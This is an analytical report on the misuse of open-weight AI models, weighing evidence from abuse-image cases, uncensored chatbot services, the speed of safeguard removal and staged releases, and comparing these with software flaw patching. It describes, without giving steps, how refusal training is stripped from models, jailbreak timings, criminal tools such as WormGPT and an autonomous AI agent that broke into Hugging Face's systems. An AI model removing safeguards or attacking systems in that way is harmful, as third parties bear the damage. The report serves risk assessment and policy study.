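Reports of misuse are better evidence of harm than downloads or software projects, but they vary in what they prove. In a confirmed incident, somebody has committed a crime or hurt someone, and there is evidence that a model played a part. A tool built for harm is evidence of preparation and perhaps of demand. Talk of misusing a model shows only that somebody has considered it, or wants others to think so.

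Confirmed incidents involving sexual images probably began within months of an open image model's release. For modified language models, the evidence is mostly tools and discussion rather than confirmed incidents, and few reports give both the release date and the date of misuse needed to calculate the time between them.

### Sexual images made with open image models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. According to the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), its analysts first saw AI-generated examples in spring 2023, and a guide that offenders shared widely dates from early that year. In September 2023, users of one dark-web forum posted 20,254 AI-generated images. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal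 under UK law.

Forum users overwhelmingly recommended one open image model, which the IWF does not name. It was probably Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image model then, whose weights became public in August 2022. If so, the guide appeared four to seven months after release, and the IWF saw the first images after six to nine months. Offenders may have started earlier, since both dates depend on when somebody noticed.

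This case provides little evidence about how quickly safeguards are removed, because the users did not have to undo any refusal training. They complained about the word filters on online image services and considered those services a security risk. Running a model offline let them avoid both the filters and the host's oversight. Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn's *Generative ML and CSAM* likewise traces AI-generated child sexual abuse material to models and techniques that an open-source community had developed for adult images.

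The IWF's later figures show rapid growth. Its analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). They assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic abuse, still a small share of all the abuse material they handle. The figures do not separate open models from closed ones, and they depend heavily on where analysts look. The single forum they studied in September 2023 yielded 2,562 realistic criminal images in one month, almost a third of the 2025 total.

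### Tools built on modified language models

Lin and colleagues looked for online services that run on modified language models. Of 853 services advertised as uncensored, 188 seemed to offer unrestricted text. The researchers could identify the models behind only 65 of these, and 52 of the 65 used at least one model without safeguards. Erotic role-play was the most common purpose, with 37 services, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers classify 43 of the 52 services as malicious, but they include erotic role-play and storytelling in that count. Erotica about adults is legal in many countries, so the 10 hacking services are better evidence of tools built for crime.

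One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. It had renamed two modified models, apparently to hide their origin. One was based on Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. Lin and colleagues published their findings in August 2025, so the service adopted the model within 16 months of that release, and perhaps much sooner. But its more expensive subscriptions also included closed models such as GPT-4, so it is unclear from the reports which model answered the abusive prompts.

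Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 posts about models without safeguards. Twenty posts promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users advised others on building their own. One of the products was WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Its seller advertised it in 2023 and said it ran on GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released in June 2021. GPT-J had no refusal training, so there were no safeguards to remove, yet WormGPT took about two years to appear. GPT-J's modest abilities or a lack of interest in chatbots before 2023 could explain the delay.

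The larger count of tools comes from 10a Labs, which classed 411 of the 1,643 software projects it counted as malicious by design. The label covers projects made for hacking, fraud or malware, but also content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. Of the 1,643 projects, 266 are cybersecurity tools or malware generators, so at least 145 of the 411 belong to other categories, such as chatbots and role-play.

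In a similar search, Lin and colleagues found that 14 of 229 projects (6%) were malicious, compared with 25% in 10a Labs' search. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling. Two security professionals read through the projects Lin and colleagues found, whereas 10a Labs again relied on AI labels that nobody had checked. 10a Labs also searched later and more widely, and it counted projects that only recommend a modified model. The true share of malicious projects is therefore uncertain, and neither study shows how many of the tools were used against a victim.

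Most of the projects also seem to have small audiences. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 "stars" (bookmarks from users who like a project) in total, an average of about seven each. One person's hacking assistant, built on a modified model, had 201.

### Extremists, fraudsters and intruders

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. It also reports that a cybercrime forum user who wanted to use AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended software for removing them. NPR does not report that either person carried out a plan, and the person in the chat room did not identify the model.

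There is stronger evidence that AI in general has helped terrorists. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that the group's records include more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. Hadley does not say how many involved open-weight models or modified versions of them. NPR notes that people have planned mass violence with popular hosted chatbots, so some or all of these cases may not have involved safeguard removal.

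Tech Against Terrorism's own tests suggest that an attacker might not need a modified model, because many unmodified models would help someone who lied about their purpose. The organisation sent single harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and about a third of the answers gave real help towards making a weapon or planning an attack. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Removing safeguards clearly made models more compliant, as two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

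Reports that name the model used in a break-in are especially rare. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of the agency's 2024 report on models with public weights, says Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login credentials. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so the theft came at most a year after release. But the wording leaves the model's role uncertain, and NTIA does not say whether the attackers had removed the model's safeguards.

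| Model | Weights released | Evidence | Grade | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Abuse images seen by the IWF in spring 2023 | Confirmed incident | 6 to 9 months |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Theft of login credentials, reported by 2024 | Confirmed incident, but the model's part is uncertain | A year at most |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | WormGPT, advertised in 2023 | Tool built for harm | About 2 years |
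| Modified Llama 3 | April 2024 (original) | Role-play service, reported in August 2025 | Service with reported abuse, but the model is uncertain | 16 months at most |
| Unknown | Unknown | Claim in a pro-ISIS chat room, reported in May 2026 | Talk of intent | Unknown |

An average of these lags would not mean much, because they end at different events, two are upper limits, and only the Llama 3 case clearly involves a model whose refusals someone had removed.

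NTIA also relays a faster case from biology, though nothing suggests misuse. Within a month of the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited the case to show that others can soon add abilities that a developer chose to leave out.

### Why the record is thin

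Misuse of a downloaded model is hard to detect, mainly because only the user sees what the model does. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its hosted Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). If they had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no requests to examine or accounts to close.

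Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of hosted models to infer what people do with comparable downloaded ones. This could reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought of, but it is a poor guide to how common they are. People who expect a host to catch them have a reason to choose a downloaded model, so the two groups of users probably differ.

Investigators who find a victim still have to connect the harm to a model. A phishing email or a piece of malicious code does not usually show whether a person or a model wrote it, or which model. Hosts can add hidden marks to a model's output, but a user who runs the model privately can leave them out. Lin and colleagues looked for the models behind the 188 working services and could not identify any for 123 of them. Of the 52 services they linked to models without safeguards, 71% also offered closed or unmodified models.

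Police and prosecutors may have better evidence, such as a suspect's computer, but it becomes public late. Hadley points out that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to charges. If a case takes two years, today's court records can describe misuse of models from 2024 but contain almost nothing about models released in 2026.

### What an absence of reports can show

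How much silence proves depends on how likely an incident is to become known. Suppose that each serious misuse of a modified model has a probability p of appearing in a public report that identifies the model. If n such incidents have happened independently, the chance of no report at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose half of all incidents come to light, investigators find the culprit in a fifth of those, they identify the model used in a fifth of the cases where they find the culprit, and half of these findings become public. Then p, the chance that an incident leads to a public report identifying the model, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. The chance of having no such reports would be 37% after 100 incidents and 5% after 300. Fraud victims often never learn who deceived them, so for fraud, an absence of reports is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

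The absence of public reports is better evidence about mass-casualty attacks, because investigators examine these thoroughly and the public soon hears of them. If each attack that used a modified model had a 50% chance of being publicly linked to it, there would be only a 3% chance that five such attacks all went unreported as misuse of a model. Investigators have not traced any known mass-casualty attack to a modified model, which is a good reason to think that such attacks have been rare or absent. They may not remain so, because the models available in 2023 or 2024 were much weaker than today's.

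The same calculation applies to the time from release to first misuse. If p is 1%, the first incident to become known would on average be the hundredth to happen, so the first misuse could have happened in the first week even if the first report came a year after release.

### The marginal-risk argument

Even a confirmed incident does not settle whether releasing the weights made matters worse, since the culprit might have done the same with something else. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore assesses the marginal risk of open models. The paper divides the assessment into six steps and works through them for two kinds of misuse:

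| Step | Searching for software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Risk without open models | Attackers already had automatic testing tools | Photo editors and face-swapping software existed, and one earlier bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
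| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms remove known images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known successful use by attackers | Several documented incidents; non-experts can make images of a chosen person |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Stopping general models is not feasible, but action against specialised models and the images is |
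| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them | People will go on misusing models already released |
| Conclusion in 2024 | Low added risk | Considerable added risk |

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They conclude that those studies did not by themselves show an added risk, but not that the studies were wrong or that open models are safe.

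People who favour open release often go further and argue that the added risk is generally small. This argument depends on three premises: anyone who would misuse the model can get comparable help elsewhere, existing defences work equally well wherever that help comes from, and defenders can adapt to any new threats, perhaps by using the same model. If all three are true, it matters little how long a model's safeguards last.

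The first premise is the easiest to challenge, because actors differ in what they could use instead of an open model. A state's hackers may have better tools than any open model, while a novice may have only a search engine. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and a release reaches all four. The largest models are hard for ordinary users to modify or run, but a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result. The offenders on the forum that the IWF studied could use online image services, but found them poor substitutes because the services had filters and using them risked getting caught.

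Tech Against Terrorism ran automated web searches on the same requests and compared the results with the models' answers. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. This weakens the claim that everything is already online. But a single such answer was enough for a model to count, and better information does not by itself give someone the materials and practical skill to build a weapon. The test also included closed models, so it does not isolate what open weights add.

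The second premise fails where defences can handle only a limited number of cases. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI-generated abuse material could overwhelm police who can deal with the existing volume. Twelve IWF analysts spent 87.5 hours assessing one month's images from one forum. A model can therefore add a good deal of harm just by making an existing crime easier to commit.

The third premise may have been sound in 2024, but it depends on how capable the models are. The finding that automatic flaw-finding adds little risk rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Since then, Epoch AI has used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on the Firefox browser. This was a controlled test, not misuse, and defenders can use the model too, but the 2024 conclusion needs new evidence before anyone relies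 on it.

Open models also lag closed ones by less than a year, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). An ability that a host can supervise in a closed model today may therefore be available without supervision in an open model by next year. People whom the host blocks can't use the closed model as a substitute for an open one.

The choice of baseline can hide this growth. If each of ten successive releases adds 5% to the expected harm from the models already available, together they raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer who counts earlier open models as substitutes will measure only a 5% increase for each release.

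Sceptics reply that terrorists do not necessarily use a capability just because it is available. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, whose article Hadley discusses, argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that AI makes them more efficient without transforming what they can do. Hadley accepts most of this but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion, because a modified model on a private computer is cheap, simple and adaptable, and no provider can withdraw it. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models eventually, but it is not evidence that they already have, and Hadley's own case records do not settle the matter.

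The marginal-risk argument is most useful when it leads to a comparison between what a particular actor can do with an open model and what they could do without one. For sexual images, that comparison already shows considerable harm from open models. For cyberattacks, the conclusion that open models add little risk is out of date, and for terrorism there is too little evidence to judge.

### Are most modified models never used for serious harm?

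Attackers are known to have used only about 1% of recorded software flaws. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 models without safeguards, and the 52 online services used 98 of them, a similar share at 0.8%. About three quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies of other models. Without the copies, the share would be at most 3.3%.

The resemblance is largely a coincidence. The figure for flaws counts evidence of attacks, while the figure for models counts use in a service, which may be harmless. The 0.8% also leaves out all private use, harmful or not, because decoy machines can record attacks on software flaws but not what somebody asks a model on a private computer.

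Still, most modified models are probably never used for serious harm. Many are near-duplicates, and people mostly use a few. One family of modified models supplies 30% of the projects that 10a Labs found, and one model appeared in 18 of the 52 services that Lin and colleagues studied. Most stated purposes are also sexual or general rather than violent or criminal. Developers advertised 413 of the 11,598 models (under 4%) for offensive cybersecurity, and some of those may serve people who test their own systems.

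A low rate of misuse among modified models would be less reassuring than a low rate of attacks on software flaws. Each flaw exposes particular software, so a flaw that nobody attacks does no harm to that software's users. Modified models, however, are often interchangeable, and any number of offenders can use the same one. If 99% of these models were never used, people could still do all the harm they wanted with the remaining 1%.

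## Where the comparison with software holds and where it fails

Software researchers can give a median time for most stages in the life of a flaw. For open-weight models, researchers have measured only the work of removing safeguards in the laboratory. Dates for the later stages come from single cases or do not exist.

| Event | Software flaws | Evidence | Open-weight models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
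| Working method in the laboratory | First exploit from a Firefox patch in just under an hour | Measured by Xiao and colleagues | Refusals removed in 1 to 45 minutes of computing | Measured by Volkov |
| First public working method | Exploit code a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026 | Measured by Lbath and colleagues | Modified copy after about 1 day (Qwen3.8-27B) or 20 days (Llama 3); none found after almost 20 months (OLMo-2-32B) | Anecdotal |
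| First known harm | CISA listing a median of 2 to 5 days after the CVE record, for flaws listed within 90 days | Measured by Lbath and colleagues | Sexual images after 6 to 9 months, if the model was Stable Diffusion; no reliable date for modified language models | Anecdotal for images, otherwise unknown |
| Developer's correction | Patch a median of 96 to 119 days after a private report | Measured by Lbath and colleagues | Time to a corrected model | Unknown |
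| Correction reaches users | 65% of vulnerable machines fixed 28 days after CISA listing, 91% after a year | Measured by Qualys | Share of users who replace their old copy | Unknown |

### Fair and misleading comparisons

The fair comparison is between the first working modified model and the first working exploit. In the laboratory, removing safeguards is faster than developing an exploit, but both figures are best cases. The public dates show no clear difference. Exploit code typically appears after 5 days, and the two modified models with known dates appeared after about 1 day and 20 days.

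Removing model safeguards and exploiting software flaws differ more in success rate than in speed. Mythos Preview built exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 Windows flaws. The security firm Flashpoint recorded 21,667 flaws in the first half of 2026, and 19% of them had public or functional exploit code, according to its *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. The share of all new flaws may be lower, since Garrity's figures imply about 35,000 new CVE records in the same period. Young, by contrast, found public modified copies of nine out of ten models and removed nearly all the refusals from the tenth. Ten models are a small sample, but it seems likely that most well-known open-weight models have a public modified copy, while most flaws have no public exploit.

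Volkov's 5 minutes can't be compared directly with the 2 to 5 days before CISA lists an attacked flaw, because only the second figure runs from publication to a confirmed attack. Comparing them would make safeguards seem to fail hundreds of times faster than software.

Other figures mislead in the opposite direction, making software seem to fail first. The fastest reported removal took 90 minutes from a model's release, while Mandiant's mean time to exploit is minus seven days. But Mandiant's mean includes zero-days, and the equivalent for a model would be modifying weights that leaked before release.

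Misuse of a model on a private computer is much harder to detect than exploitation of a software flaw, so the gap between days for software exploitation and months for AI-generated sexual images does not show that people are slower to misuse models.

### One method works on many models

An exploit usually depends on one flaw in one program, so an attacker needs a new exploit for the next flaw. But the same few methods of removing safeguards work on many models, which is how one account modified 72 model families in 79 days. When one method fails, as on Gemma 4, another may work.

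AI is narrowing this difference because attackers may no longer need a specialist for each flaw. They still have to pay for each flaw separately, about $1,000 to $2,000 in the tests of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, and many attempts fail.

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, the weakness is in its design, so it resembles a whole class of software flaws more than a single flaw. One such class is memory-safety bugs, which let an attacker read or change memory that should be out of reach. Vendors can patch these bugs one at a time or write new code in a programming language that prevents most of them. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, which Lbath and colleagues cite as evidence for such languages.

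The closest equivalent to a software fix is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that an attacker gains less by removing its refusals. Models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted tampering for much longer than models with defences added after training. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* therefore goes too far in arguing that there is no evidence that new training approaches will withstand tampering. But filtering can't repair a model that is already public.

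### Old copies remain in use

Open-weight models have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Licences are a poor substitute for recalling a model. Meta's licence forbids military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes.

Flawed software also stays in use. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* points out that many systems cannot be patched and many others never are. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems and medical devices among those that are slow to be patched.

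People keep unpatched software and modified models for different reasons. Software owners generally want the fix, and vendors can make it easier to install. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically offers a patch to 90% of enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. People who choose a modified model want one that doesn't refuse requests, so an easier update would not persuade them to replace it. They can also keep the file on a computer that never connects to the developer.

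### Other people bear the risk

Software owners install fixes largely to protect themselves, whereas someone who uses a modified model for fraud or abuse harms other people, who have no control over the model.

Attackers can steal customers' data from an unpatched machine or use it to reach other networks, so its owner's delay can harm other people too. Governments sometimes set deadlines for patching. Garrity explains that a 2026 CISA directive calls for fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. A similar deadline for replacing modified models would be hard to enforce, because it would apply to people who may already intend to break the law and whose copies nobody can see.

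Removable safeguards still protect third parties from people who do not bother to look for a modified copy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats this protection as the safeguards' main value, since it assumes skilled attackers can remove them. Nobody has measured how much casual misuse the safeguards prevent.

### How long a flaw or a model stays useful to attackers

A software flaw becomes less useful to attackers as owners install the fix, but it can stay useful for years. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026, 55 (11%) were more than four years old when the first evidence of an attack appeared, according to Garrity's full analysis.

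A modified model keeps its abilities as it ages. It becomes less useful to an attacker only if the attacker's targets become better defended or a better model appears. Better models appear often. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models reached the scores of closed models on twelve security benchmarks after about eight months, and other evaluators put the lag at four to seven months.

Patching a software flaw takes an option away from attackers, but releasing a better open-weight model leaves them the old one and adds another. Criminals may also start using a model only long after its release. WormGPT's seller advertised it about two years after the release of the model it reportedly ran on.

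### Why software's disclosure norms may not suit AI

People have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether AI developers should copy the customs of software security. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated text, but held back the largest version because of concerns about misuse. The company called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who built and published their own version, objected that the delay before publishing a software flaw is often only about a month. OpenAI released the largest version 264 days after the announcement.

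In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn against borrowing the software norm without checking that its assumptions hold. They ask whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain most when they have enough skill to apply the knowledge but could not have found it themselves, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if publication helps them find an effective fix that they can distribute easily.

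Publishing a software flaw does well by this test. Attackers might have found the flaw anyway, the vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it. Publication does worse in other fields. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, which many building owners could not afford.

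Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to resemble the locks, because they exploit the way people deal with one another. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise colleagues by their voices, a useful habit that is hard to change. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but companies would have to monitor calls and tolerate false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't consider the other benefits of publishing AI research, such as scientific progress and economic growth.

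Their account of software now looks too favourable, since patches often take months and some fail. But the argument depends only on software being easier to fix than social habits. Patching records support that, since most machines get the fix within a year, though nobody has comparable figures for how quickly people stop trusting a familiar voice.

The argument is weakest for hacking. If someone uses a model to attack software, the vendor can patch the software and distribute the fix like any other patch. The argument is stronger for fraud and sexual images, where there may be no faulty code to correct.

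Modified models resemble software exploits in that people can use them without the skill to make them. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some exploit code is so easy to use that people with very little expertise can benefit from it. The same is true of a modified model that somebody else has compressed to run on home computers.

### The case from open-source software

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that open models may be safer than closed ones, just as open-source software benefits from having many people inspect it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, accept part of this argument. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may examine it and how far.

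One objection to the comparison is that outsiders can fix open-source software more thoroughly than they can fix most open-weight models. In an open-source project, an outsider can often trace a bug to its cause, write a correction and offer it to the maintainers. If the maintainers refuse it, the outsider can start a separate version of the project. With most open-weight models, outsiders can adjust the weights but do not have the training data. They may be unable to tell why the model misbehaves or to rebuild it without the fault, so a thorough correction has to come from the original developer.

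Defenders of open release rely on several premises, some better supported than others. Outside scrutiny does find weaknesses. Independent researchers, who needed access to the weights for their work, showed that defences against safeguard removal were much weaker than their designers had reported.

There is much less evidence that such findings improve the safeguards of open-weight models. A talk on the *State of Jailbreaks* at the research organisation FAR.AI reported that breaking the safeguards on providers' latest models might take 30 minutes for some providers and five hours for others. It also reported that progress on safeguards had been much slower where attackers could alter the weights. Open-source software has a milder form of the same problem, since volunteers fix only a small share of the flaws that AI systems report in bulk.

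The premise that defenders benefit from AI has better support. From January to October 2026, vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many CVE records for their own software as a year earlier, while third parties issued 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most so far from AI discovery of flaws. Garrity likewise expects access to advanced models to help defenders more than attackers. But these gains may come largely from closed models, so they do not show that defenders need open weights.

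An incident in July 2026 is more direct evidence in favour of open weights. An autonomous AI agent broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the material private. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which recounts the case, cautions that no one has measured how often hosted models refuse such work or how much GLM 5.2 contributed. It also suggests that hosts could instead give emergency access to responders whose identity they have checked.

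The same paper notes that extra users add protection only if they put the model to defensive use. The comparison with open-source software is weakest here, because a programmer's correction can reach everyone who installs the next version, while a company's private use of a model protects nobody else unless it leads to a fix that others adopt.

Part of the case for open weights is unrelated to security. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights let people own an AI instead of using it on a company's terms, but acknowledges that nobody can then stop criminals from using it. Records of attacks and patches don't measure the value of that ownership.

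### The patch lies outside the model

Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish accidents from deliberate misuse. If a text generator produces racist abuse that nobody asked for, its developer can correct the model, and most users will want the corrected version. But an attacker will keep the old version, so defenders have to change whatever the attacker could use it against.

This kind of change is the real counterpart to a software patch. When Mozilla fixed the undisclosed flaw that GLM-5.3 had used against Firefox, the fix protected updated browsers from that flaw whether the attacker used GLM-5.3, a modified copy, a closed model or no AI at all. Defenders did not need to find or delete any copies of the model. Someone still had to write the fix and users had to install it, so the patching records give some idea of how long such protection takes to spread.

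For biological weapons, the equivalent of a software patch would be better defences against disease. The essay *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that much better biodefence could eventually remove the danger from open models with advanced biological skills. It estimates that releasing such models without that biodefence would cause expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, which corresponds to roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year. These figures are judgements about hypothetical releases, but on this reasoning the same weights could be far more dangerous before a defence exists than after.

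Some harms may have no equivalent of a software patch. An offender can make sexual images of a real person with only a photograph and a suitable model, without breaching any system the victim could secure. Removing the images afterwards can limit their spread but does not undo the abuse.

The newsletter EHO Musings compares AI capability to an earthquake. When buildings collapse, it argues, many people share the blame for not protecting them against a known threat. It concludes that whether a model's weights are open or closed reveals little about whether the systems around it are safe. The analogy supports strengthening those systems, but it doesn't justify ignoring how developers release models, because a developer can delay publishing weights until defenders have finished more of that work, which nobody can do with an earthquake.

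## What the timelines imply for staged release

Delaying the release of a model's weights helps only if defenders use the time for work that still protects people afterward. OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nearly nine months in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

### GPT-2's release in steps

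OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes. It published the smallest when it announced the model in February 2019, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November. Between releases, the company looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers to study how convincing the model's text was and whether software could detect it.

By November, OpenAI's detector detected about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too inaccurate to rely on alone. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does not show that the delay prevented misuse, because few people may have wanted to misuse a model that often wrote incoherently.

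Despite the delay, two students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated the largest version of GPT-2 and published their weights in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI did. The GPT-2 case therefore supports using staged release to study a model, but not to keep it from capable people who want it.

Few developers of open-weight models report following OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models and several image and video models, and none of it mentioned staged deployment. Some developers may have staged a release without reporting it.

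A developer can also release only part of a model. In a split deployment, the user's device runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. But the device and server have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers can also reconstruct the layers on the server if these are a small part of a small model, and Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much harder this is for large models.

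### What the Mythos Preview partners fixed

Anthropic announced its partner programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks was a main reason for limiting access to the model (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). The first partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Partners at first had to keep their findings confidential, but Anthropic lifted that restriction a month later (ITPro, *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*).

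Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
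|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers had asked to receive flaws unchecked, so the reported flaws are not all among the confirmed ones. Many reports were only weeks old, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

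By early November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, according to figures from Lbath and colleagues that cover flaws of every severity. The true share may be somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The weights of GLM-5.3, a comparable model, had been public for nine weeks by then, and most of the reported flaws were probably still open when the weights were released.

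Organisations that owned the code did better at patching than open-source projects. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these customers fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Early access to a model therefore most helps recipients who can also make and install the repairs.

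### How soon open-weight models caught up

Open-weight models matched Mythos Preview at some tasks sooner than at others. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, about two months after Project Glasswing began. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that the model performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding particular kinds of flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cautions that these results do not show GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at building exploits.

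GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap in August. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. By then, the best closed models had improved too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's tests on ExploitBench, a set of exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and the newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

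Models with similar scores for general ability can differ greatly in hacking skill. Kimi K3 tied with GLM-5.3 on a broad index of intelligence tests. But when US and UK government institutes tested K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never made the target run code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

Several groups have estimated the general lag in cybersecurity, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, and the UK AI Security Institute, whose figures appear in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

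| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 with the leading US models | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, benchmarks | Record scores on twelve security tests since 2024 | About 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |
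| Lbath and colleagues, real software | First documented case of finding flaws unaided, with most reports correct | About 10 months |

The UK institute found a lag of 6 to 10 months in tests between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Lbath and colleagues fitted one lag to almost three years of scores, which may explain why their estimate is longer than more recent ones. Their figure for real software is an upper limit, because someone may have used an open-weight model in this way earlier without reporting it.

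The lower estimates are the safer guide for a developer planning a delay, because attackers need only one adequate model. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so a small criminal group might have to wait for a smaller model or rent access to a large one.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. In between, it tested the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones, but this count does not show how many were fixed before the weights came out.

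An AI governance researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights. The head start was probably not exclusive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed subscriptions and prices for the hosted model while the weights were still pending, so paying customers could apparently use it too.

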